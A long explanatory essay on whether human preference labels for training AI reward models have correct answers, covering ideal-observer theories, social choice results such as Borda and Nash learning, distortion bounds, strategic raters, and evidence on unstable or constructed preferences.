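David Hume considered a similar problem in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). If beauty is a matter of feeling, nobody's feeling seems to be mistaken, yet Hume thought it absurd to call the minor poet John Ogilby Milton's equal. He concluded that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience comparing many works, and no prejudice.

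Hume illustrates delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. A majority vote would have discarded both correct labels. The story also suggests finding good judges by testing them where someone can check the answer, as developers do when they screen raters with questions whose answers they already know.

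But a rater who passes such a test may have no special authority on other questions. The key at the bottom of the cask confirmed the tasters' judgment, but nothing comparable could confirm a judgment about a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". Hume's own taste is a reason for caution. He thought calling John Bunyan the equal of Joseph Addison was as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife, but many later critics have thought Bunyan the greater writer.

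Roderick Firth described an ideal moral judge in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine every situation, has no personal stake or special attachments, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. For Firth, to call an act right is to say that any such observer would react to it in a certain way. A harmfulness label would be correct if it matched that reaction, even if most raters disagreed.

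Real raters can be closer to this ideal in some respects than in others. Fleisig and colleagues note that a member of an affected community may understand a comment's context better than other raters. That person's label may be far from the average because the average reflects prejudice. But the same person could also have a stake in the outcome, and Firth's observer must have none. Developers have to decide whether knowledge or detachment matters more for the label they want.

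In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes a procedure instead of a perfect person. People begin with their considered judgments, leaving out those they made while upset, hesitant or likely to gain from a particular answer. They look for principles that would account for these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other until the two agree. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium. Cisco's revisions resemble part of this process, as when a reviewer decides that professional criticism shouldn't count as harassment and changes the definition. Rawls would also allow the reviewer to keep the definition and give up the initial judgment.

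Others apply the idea to what people want. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton imagines Lonnie, a sick traveller who craves milk without realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. The distinction between the two selves matters for labelling, because a fully informed person would have no use for most chatbot replies. Someone who knew PostgreSQL perfectly wouldn't need a lesson in it, but might want one for their earlier self. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) extends the idea to humanity and proposes that a powerful AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

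Ideal judges may still disagree. Hume admitted that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard could decide between such preferences. Richard Brandt objected to Firth in 1955 that observers with all the required qualities could react differently to the same act. Firth's definition would make an act neither right nor wrong if some ideal observers approved of it and others didn't. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium.

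A defender can restrict the view to questions on which ideal judges would agree. Yudkowsky does something similar, giving weight to people's extrapolated wishes where they converge. The "Jabberwocky" recipes would then have no correct ranking, while a reply with a false citation could still be worse than an honest one. This restriction is reasonable, but it leaves developers unsure which labeling questions have correct answers, since nobody knows which ones ideal judges would agree on.

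No one can collect an ideal judge's labels. Developers can only give real raters more time, reliable sources and the best arguments on each side, and then see how their labels change. If most raters who change their minds switch from reply A to reply B, that is some evidence that a better judge would prefer B.

But knowing more doesn't always bring a rater closer to the final answer. Suppose a reply cites an invented article in a real medical journal. A rater who checks only that the journal exists will trust the reply more, and is more likely to choose the wrong reply than a rater who checked nothing. A rater who also looks for the article will find that the model made it up.

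## The view that the objective is a group's combined judgment

Two raters can check every claim in a reply and still disagree about whether the reply is good. A developer who trains a single model for both has to combine their labels. Some researchers conclude that, when people disagree for reasons other than error, the true objective is the result of combining their judgments by a fair rule.

This view treats a group's combined judgment as setting the objective, much as an election decides who becomes mayor. Votes are not noisy measurements of who the mayor already is, and a different voting rule or town boundary might have produced a different winner. On this view, choosing the raters and the rule for combining their judgments is likewise part of choosing the objective. The view doesn't extend to plain matters of fact, such as whether Jacob Zuma is in office, because raters' judgments can't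 change them.

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Halpern, Micha and colleagues apply it to reward models in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). They point out that fitting one score per reply to conflicting preferences combines those preferences, even if the developer hasn't thought about how.

### The voting rule inside reward learning

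A reward model is trained on a prompt, two replies and a label, but the label also depends on information the model never receives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this information hidden context. It can include the rater's identity and the question the rater was asked. In one public dataset from Anthropic, some raters judged which reply was more helpful and others judged which was more harmful. If a developer pools their labels, the model receives no information about which question each rater was answering.

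Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when preferences depend on hidden context, the Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the chance that a rater prefers it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate adjustable score for each reply.

The proof is short. Training raises or lowers each score until no change would make the labels more probable. For any reply y, this happens when the average win rate that the formula predicts equals the average win rate in the labels:

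average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z))) = average over rivals z of P(y preferred to z)

If the predicted rate were too low, raising the reply's score would improve the fit. The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side is larger for a reply with a higher score, because that reply has a bigger lead over every rival. Ranking replies by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

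Suppose raters compare three answers to the PostgreSQL request. A is the command prompt, C is the speech, and B is one sentence of the speech followed by the prompt. Sixty percent of the raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
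| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B wins, although a majority of raters put A first. No single set of scores can match all three win rates, so the fitted scores imply that raters choose B over A 58% of the time, when the actual rate is only 40%. If the developer removes C, which nobody ranked first, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins.

B's victory is defensible because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count tends to select replies that are acceptable to nearly everyone. Critics object that this favors bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

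But the same rankings could also arise if B is the full speech and C is a clumsier paraphrase of it. Then 60% of raters prefer the command prompt to either speech, 40% prefer either speech to the prompt, and everyone prefers B to C. B wins only because the developer happened to include a worse copy of it. This is a realistic problem because language models often produce many near-copies of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that are similar to many others, though the developer must first decide how to measure similarity.

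The result also depends on how often each reply appears in the comparisons. If A and B are equally common, B wins when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled replies, and A wins when C makes up less. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which looks like data cleaning but changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that it produces the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first.

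An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose that developers choose the rule openly by changing the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates it, as removing C showed.

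Real reward models compute every score from shared parameters instead of storing a separate score for each reply, so they can score replies that no rater has seen. Sharing parameters can break even the Borda count's guarantee that one reply will score above another if every rater prefers it. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that a simple linear reward model can violate this guarantee.

### What comparisons leave out

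A comparison records which reply a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users value a reply without the grant information (A) at 0.6 and a reply with it (B) at 0.5. The other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1.

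If everyone chooses the reply they value more, A wins 80% of the comparisons. But the average values, or utilities, are

A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48

B: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60

Collecting more comparisons of this kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. Their proof uses two imaginary populations in which everyone values A at 0. In the first, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so their labels are indistinguishable, even though B is better than A on average in the first and worse in the second.

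Comparisons rank replies by average utility when the differences between people behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every reply. The Pell Grant case is different because the students who gain most from B gain nothing from A.

Developers can also collect more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The time a rater takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each reply.

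Inconsistent answers also contain some of the missing information. A person who slightly prefers A will often choose B, while a person who badly needs B will almost always choose it. Suppose each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, with that person's utilities in place of the scores and the difference between them multiplied by a number β. A larger β means that choices follow utilities more reliably. With β at 5, A, the less useful reply, wins only 49.9% of comparisons in the Pell Grant example, whereas it would win by a wide margin if people always chose the reply they preferred.

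### How much average utility a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this model to measure how much average utility a method can lose. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the method could deliver half the average utility that a developer who knew everyone's utilities could provide.

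Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person contributes one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 when β is large. The loss grows with β because more reliable choices contain less information about how strongly people feel.

The proof uses a population whose choices split evenly on every pair of replies. With β at 5, suppose about 20% of people value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special reply at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When the special reply is compared with another, the minority choose it 99% of the time and the majority reject it 62% of the time. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from an even split.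 The majority is four times as large, so the two effects cancel. The special reply therefore can't be identified from the labels, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other reply is 0.08.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. Developers train a model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, instead of giving each reply a score. Two policies then compete by each writing a reply, and the policy whose reply people would prefer wins. The goal of training is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

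In the three-reply example, that policy always gives A, which beats each rival 60 to 40. Sometimes majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each reply then loses to another, so the policy mixes them, as a good rock-paper-scissors player mixes moves. The possible opponents include the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that if this opponent can't win the game, its average utility is at most the unavoidable factor times the trained policy's.

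Standard reward learning has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it selects the Borda winner, whose distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable factor, or about 6.4 when β is 5. Gölz and colleagues note that the same concern applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The top-ranked chatbot may not give users the highest average utility.

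Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay close to the starting model. In their example, raters mostly compare each of two replies with a third that the starting model hardly ever writes. The two replies' scores then depend mainly on how each does against the third, and the worse reply can score higher. The policy cannot move far enough from the starting model to produce the third reply, so it produces the worse of the other two.

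That result made standard RLHF look much worse than Nash learning, but later work has narrowed the gap. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the starting model writes. If the two distributions match and the developer caps extreme scores, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant. Developers can therefore keep reward models and still avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of replies that the starting model tends to write.

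Neither method gives groups influence in proportion to their size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives the example of two groups that prefer different replies, one group very slightly larger than the other. Without a penalty, both methods always produce the larger group's favourite. The paper's alternative, population-proportional alignment, would produce each reply about half the time. This is fairer to the groups, but each user would still get the reply they like less about half the time.

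### Different replies for different groups

An assistant that knows something about its users doesn't have to give them all the same answer. Suppose half of users value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, and the other half value them the reverse. Any fixed mix of the two replies gives an average utility of 0.5, while giving each person their favourite raises the average to 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends distortion guarantees to groups that the developer names in advance. Training a separate policy for each group is easy only if the groups don't overlap. A retired software engineer, for example, may count as both retired and technical, but still gets only one answer. Treating every combination as its own group could turn ten groups into 1,024, with little data for most of them.

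The proposed solution, a group-conditioned policy, keeps a mix of replies for each group. Each user gets a weighted blend of the mixes for all their groups, and each new comparison updates the mixes for every group that the person who made it belongs to. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning provides only for the whole population. The policy's average utility within each group is within the unavoidable factor of what that group's own best fixed mix would achieve.

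Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They defined six overlapping groups: everyone, plus groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each learning method learned from one simulated comparison per person in the training set, and the researchers evaluated it on other people's ratings. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 for the group-conditioned policy and 1.28 for Nash learning, which means the group's best fixed mix would have provided 8% more utility than the policy and 28% more than Nash learning.

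Serving the four coffees in equal proportions had a worst-group distortion of 1.12, which was also better than Nash learning's. Nash learning raised the population's average utility, but at the expense of several groups.

The simulated raters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, and the theory's guarantees don't cover that case. When Brodkey and colleagues made the choices noisier (β = 4), the figures were similar (1.09 and 1.27). However, they selected the groups after looking at about a tenth of the ratings, and deliberately included some groups whose tastes differed from the average. A developer who picks less informative groups can expect a smaller benefit.

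### Who votes, and whether they vote honestly

If the objective is a group's combined judgment, someone has to choose the group. In the PostgreSQL example, B wins when 60% of raters put A first, but A wins when more than two thirds do. A developer could therefore reverse the result by recruiting a few more people who use databases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that direct preference optimization has the same problem, because removing the explicit reward model does not supply "a theory of whose preferences count".

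Developers who know who their raters are can weight the labels to match a chosen population, such as the product's users. But what an assistant writes also affects others, such as board members who read a misleading forecast or a pet whose owner asks how to discipline it. A vote can't settle who should be included, because someone would first have to decide who votes. The best reply to this objection is that every labelling method selects a group, and critics can challenge the selection more easily when the developer states it. Most of the labels for InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors who were not chosen to represent any larger group.

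Raters may also lie to get the result they want. Suppose that everyone who puts A first pretends to prefer the speech, C, to the compromise, B. B's Borda count falls from 0.7 to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. A wins even if only slightly more than a third of them lie.

Raters can also manipulate methods other than the Borda count. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves this for two methods designed for raters with diverse preferences. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the resulting policy arbitrarily bad in the worst case by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

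Some rules for combining people's preferences give them no reason to lie. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove this for random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random. A person's report matters only if that person is chosen, and in that case telling the truth serves them best. The same is true of voting separately on each pair of replies and ignoring how strongly people say they prefer one. Both results assume that each person's utility from a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's known features.

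A rule that encourages honesty by ignoring claims about how strongly people feel also ignores the sincere claims. It would ignore the low-income students' greater need for the grant information along with any exaggerated complaints about it.

Manipulation may be a minor concern when a company pays contractors who don't know how it will use their labels. It is more serious when labels come from the public, who care about the result and can organize. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

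### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The claim that the Pell Grant reply is better on average assumes that one person's utility can be added to another's, which the labels don't establish. Suppose a developer rescales each person's utilities so that their favourite reply is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. A then averages 0.8 and B averages 0.2, which reverses the result without changing anyone's ranking. A also comes out ahead if the developer keeps the original numbers but multiplies the low-income students' utilities by less than 0.4.

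Defenders of average utility often appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Wojtowicz and colleagues summarize it, a group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if its preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under risk and it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The theorem supports adding utilities, but the two sides disagree about the weights, which it does not determine.

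People easily make rough comparisons of this kind in everyday life. Most would agree that missing out on money for college is worse than having to skim a paragraph about it. Such judgments can justify choosing B in the Pell Grant case, but they come from whoever makes the comparison, so the result no longer depends only on the raters' labels.

Even if people's utilities can be compared, a developer may not want to maximize the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's utilities rather than adding them favours the reply worth 2 to everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the most intense preferences could be dangerous, because a few fanatics could outweigh a large majority with milder preferences.

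### Whether a vote can make a harmful answer right

If the combined judgment is the objective, a harmful reply seems to become correct once enough people prefer it. A panel of ancient Greeks could have approved a defence of slavery under any of these voting rules. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) criticizes AI companies for treating crowd workers' rankings as enough to align a model with human values and calls the method "woefully insufficient" for safe or ethical AI.

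One reply is that a fair vote makes a decision legitimate rather than right. Citizens can think a law is unjust and still accept that parliament had the authority to pass it. Similarly, a developer could follow the combined judgment because no individual, including the developer, has a better claim to decide for everyone. This defence is plausible when people disagree about how blunt an assistant should be, but much weaker when the majority votes to harm people who had no say.

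Developers can also limit what a vote can do. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize average utility while capping the harm to any individual or group. In the Pell Grant case, a rule that no group's utility may fall below 0.3 would exclude a policy that always gives A, even if nearly all users preferred it. The developer still has to choose the minimum and decide which groups count. Raters could vote on those limits too, but then a majority could remove a limit and harm the people it was meant to protect.

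## The view that there is often no settled preference to measure

A voting rule can combine preferences only if the voters have some, and some researchers think that many labels don't reflect any preference that existed before someone asked the question. For example, one of the three PostgreSQL raters might never have used a database and have no view about which reply is better. The form requires a choice, so the rater picks the speech, but might just as easily pick the command prompt a week later.

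Behavioural scientists describe two ways people can answer a question without having a settled preference. They may have no opinion but answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, which is called a non-attitude. Or they may form an opinion only while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind. This is called a constructed preference, and different wording might have produced a different one.

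### Evidence from surveys and gambles

The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. On whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on that question and the rest were answering more or less at random.

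Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews in 1975 and disagreed. People can answer a vague question differently each time even if their opinion hasn't changed, and once Achen corrected for this kind of error, the underlying opinions looked very stable. So the same unstable answers could come from people who have no opinion or from people who have one but were asked bad questions.

Preference reversals are harder to explain as error. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets like this one:

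- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Careless answers should have produced many reversals in the other direction too, but those were much rarer. The usual explanation is that naming a price makes people think about the dollar amounts, while choosing makes them think about the odds.

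Slovic's "The Construction of Preference" (1995) argues that people often have no ready-made ranking for a question to reveal. In an experiment by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988), people chose between two road-safety programmes. One would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds chose the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same table with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Almost all their answers implied that the cheaper programme was better.

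Something similar may happen when raters score replies instead of comparing them. Bansal and colleagues asked some raters to explain their labels, to find out why the two methods so often gave different results. For one pair, the raters who compared the replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the replies marked the denser one down for being dense. But different people did the two tasks, so the difference could be due to personal taste.

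People also defend choices they did not make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 crowd workers compare pairs of chatbot replies and explain some of their choices. Four times per worker, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. Workers did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One worker picked a reply linking the name "morning star" to Venus and then, after the swap, praised the other reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

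Wu takes this as evidence that the labels don't reflect stable preferences. But 34.5% of the explanations fitted the reply the worker had originally chosen, and only 21% drew on the substitute. Most of the others were too vague to match to either reply. A person can also have a real preference between two short texts and forget a moment later which one they picked, so failing to notice the swap doesn't show that they had no preference.

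### How often raters repeat their own labels

A more direct test is to show raters the same item again, which researchers seldom do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported raters' self-consistency. They then had 16 crowd workers label 50 items for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive, and label the same items again two weeks later.

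The workers repeated their own labels 74% of the time, only slightly more often than they agreed with each other (67%). The most consistent worker repeated their own labels 81.5% of the time. The researchers had picked items that divided earlier raters, so self-consistency on ordinary items is probably higher.

For chatbot replies, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so 59% is further above chance than it would be with only two options. These people were judging replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so their changes of mind can't have come from guessing what a stranger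 wanted, which the PostgreSQL raters had to do.

Moral choices can be much steadier. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of two studies, 52 people made the same six choices repeatedly over two weeks, mixed in with many others, and the patients switched sides on the screen. People picked their usual patient at least 99% of the time on three easy choices, and 86% to 88% of the time on three contested ones. This measure can't fall below 50%, and it gives higher figures than the others. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions about 76% of the time.

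Narrower questions may also help. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight raters scored the similarity of pairs of replies from 1 to 5, then scored three of the pairs again with the replies in reverse order. Their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. The raters may have remembered some pairs, since they saw no more than a few dozen others in between, but judging how alike two replies are also leaves less to decide than judging which is better.

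### Inconsistent scores in two feedback datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues make the fullest case that the problem affects the data used to train AI systems. They studied PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. They used a language model to rate the similarity of each pair of prompts, with 1 for identical prompts. They then compared the scores that the same rater gave to similar prompts, with a minimum similarity of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. The two scores were at least 15 points apart, which the researchers counted as inconsistent, in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

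Neither count measures changes of mind very well. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved identical replies, and a rater has good reason to score two different replies to the same prompt differently. An appendix gives a far larger count for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs, with no explanation for the difference.

The PluriHarms count comes from seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. For example, they expected a request for ways to win the trust of children under 12 to score higher than one about teenagers. By their later classification, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results were expected differences of this kind.

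The remaining three pairs are a better test, because a researcher judged that the two prompts in each pair asked for the same thing. Raters still scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average scores were 80 and 65, so the wording influenced the panel as a whole. Perhaps the second request sounds more like ordinary engineering. A critic could reply that the prompts are not quite equivalent, and only one researcher judged that they were.

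The most striking evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt differently. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four classes:

| Class | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
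| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 91 and 50 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

They reason that nobody's view of a routine greeting could justify all three scores. The Kanye West answer, by contrast, could seem balanced one day and evasive another.

The 57% is a share of these 44 cases, not of all labels. Since the researchers kept only repeats with scores at least 15 points apart, the sample can't be used to estimate how often raters repeat their scores accurately. The classes also depend on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classed as non-attitudes. This result follows largely from how Ghafouri and colleagues applied their scheme,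 though they see it as support for the scheme. PRISM users often saw several replies side by side, so a plain greeting may have scored well next to a poor reply and badly next to a charming one.

### Inconsistency and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters push the results toward lower harm scores. For each rater, they took the variance of the scores for prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided it by the variance of an equal number of that rater's scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across all prompts. Raters with higher ratios tended to give lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65. The less consistent half of the panel scored prompts about 13 points lower than the more consistent half.

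This ratio isn't calculated from repeated labels, so its correlation with leniency doesn't establish that inconsistency is more than harmless noise. A rater who gives 10 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods gets a high ratio, even if they would give the same scores every week, while someone who gives 95 to nearly everything on the subject gets a low one. The correlation may only show that people who object to whole topics give higher scores than people who look at what each prompt asks for.

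The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes is about 11%, and the figure comes close to 18.6% only if the other 11 are added. The changed verdicts are also not necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained reward model, and if the ratio partly measures strictness, filtering would leave the decision to stricter raters.

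### Weak preferences and careless raters

Someone who defends the usual methods can accept that people waver. If a rater picks reply A on 75% of occasions and B on 25%, this naturally suggests that the rater slightly prefers A. The Bradley-Terry model was built for such cases and would give a score difference of 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable, but they worry that other things produce the same split. For example, a rater who always clicks the left-hand reply will also pick A 75% of the time if A appears on the left that often.

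The retest figure of 68% could arise in at least two ways. People might have an 80/20 leaning on every comparison, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and then every label would be weak evidence of a preference. Or they might have a firm preference on 36% of comparisons and choose at random on the other 64%, and then most labels would tell us nothing about their preferences. Telling these cases apart takes more than two labels per comparison.

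The kidney choices suggest that people had weak preferences rather than answering at random, at least in that task. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained. People were least consistent when the weights they gave made the two patients nearly equal, as one would expect if they had preferences and faced a close call. Answers to easy choices were almost perfectly stable, which also limits how far the view extends, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept.

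Inattention explains some of the remaining inconsistency. Abercrombie and colleagues admit that it may have contributed to their results, and a bored rater is especially likely to click carelessly on a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, though a rater can pass a check and drift off later. Better evidence comes from the kidney study, where people took longer on all three contested choices when they departed from their usual answer, whereas haste would have made them quicker. On one choice, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 when they didn't.

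A constructed preference can still deserve respect when it belongs to the person who made the request, as when a woman reads a draft of her Valentine's card and decides she wants a joke in it. The argument is weaker when a paid rater constructs a preference about a card that somebody else will send. The sender has no special reason to accept the rater's choice, because she might have constructed a different preference from the same drafts.

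Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers leave greetings out of preference data, ask about accuracy and clarity separately, and let raters answer "unsure" without penalty. These changes would be worthwhile even if non-attitudes were rare, because they would also help raters who have an opinion that the form doesn't let them express.

### When neither option is better

Some choices may instead be unstable because the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that such options exist, and his example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. Many people would still be torn, which suggests that the careers were not equal to begin with.

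The two "Jabberwocky" bean recipes could be like this. Suppose a rater thinks neither is better, and the developer then corrects a typo in the "mumbling pot" version. The rater always prefers the corrected version to the original, but still can't rank it against the "kitchen-bramble" version and picks each of those two half the time.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can fit these choices. The rater splits evenly between the rival and each "mumbling pot" version, so all three would need the same score, but the rater always picks the corrected version over the original. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores imply that the rater picks the corrected version over its rival 68% of the time. The reward model would then contain a preference that the rater doesn't have, and training could amplify it.

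Ruth Chang, in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), agrees that two options can be unequal without either being better, but denies that such options are always incomparable. She compares Mozart's creativity with that of a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, from a talentless one to Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than the talentless painter. Chang thinks one small improvement can't make a painter impossible to compare with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. She calls them "on a par".

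Sceptics reply that the person choosing may not know which option is better. Someone who is unsure which of two careers is better will also stay unsure if one of them offers a small raise. Chang answers that ignorance can't explain every case, since people can usually tell whether they prefer the taste of a cup of coffee or a cup of tea. They may still find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly improved coffee doesn't taste better than the tea either. John Broome offers another explanation, that "better" is vague and there is sometimes no fact about whether it applies.

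On all of these accounts, careful people can choose differently on different days. One contested kidney choice was between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, and one who would gain 20 and had waited three. They also differed in weight, dependants and ability to work. Boerstler and colleagues treat such cases as close calls on a single scale of priority, but some participants may have had no such scale. One test would be to add a year to the life one patient would gain. That should sway people who see a near-tie and leave the others as torn as before.

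Incomparability differs from a non-attitude because the rater may have thought hard and reached a settled view that neither reply is better. A form that offers only "A", "B" and "equally good" has no accurate answer for that rater. Developers could add an "I can't rank these" option, although tired raters would probably tick it too.

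## Whether data can separate error from real difference

Suppose two raters picked at random agree on 73% of comparisons. If every comparison has a right answer, raters who are each independently right 84% of the time would agree this often, because the probability that both are right or both are wrong is 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. Fixed differences in taste would produce the same rate. If 84% of people firmly prefer one reply and 16% firmly prefer the other, two people picked at random share a preference with the same probability.

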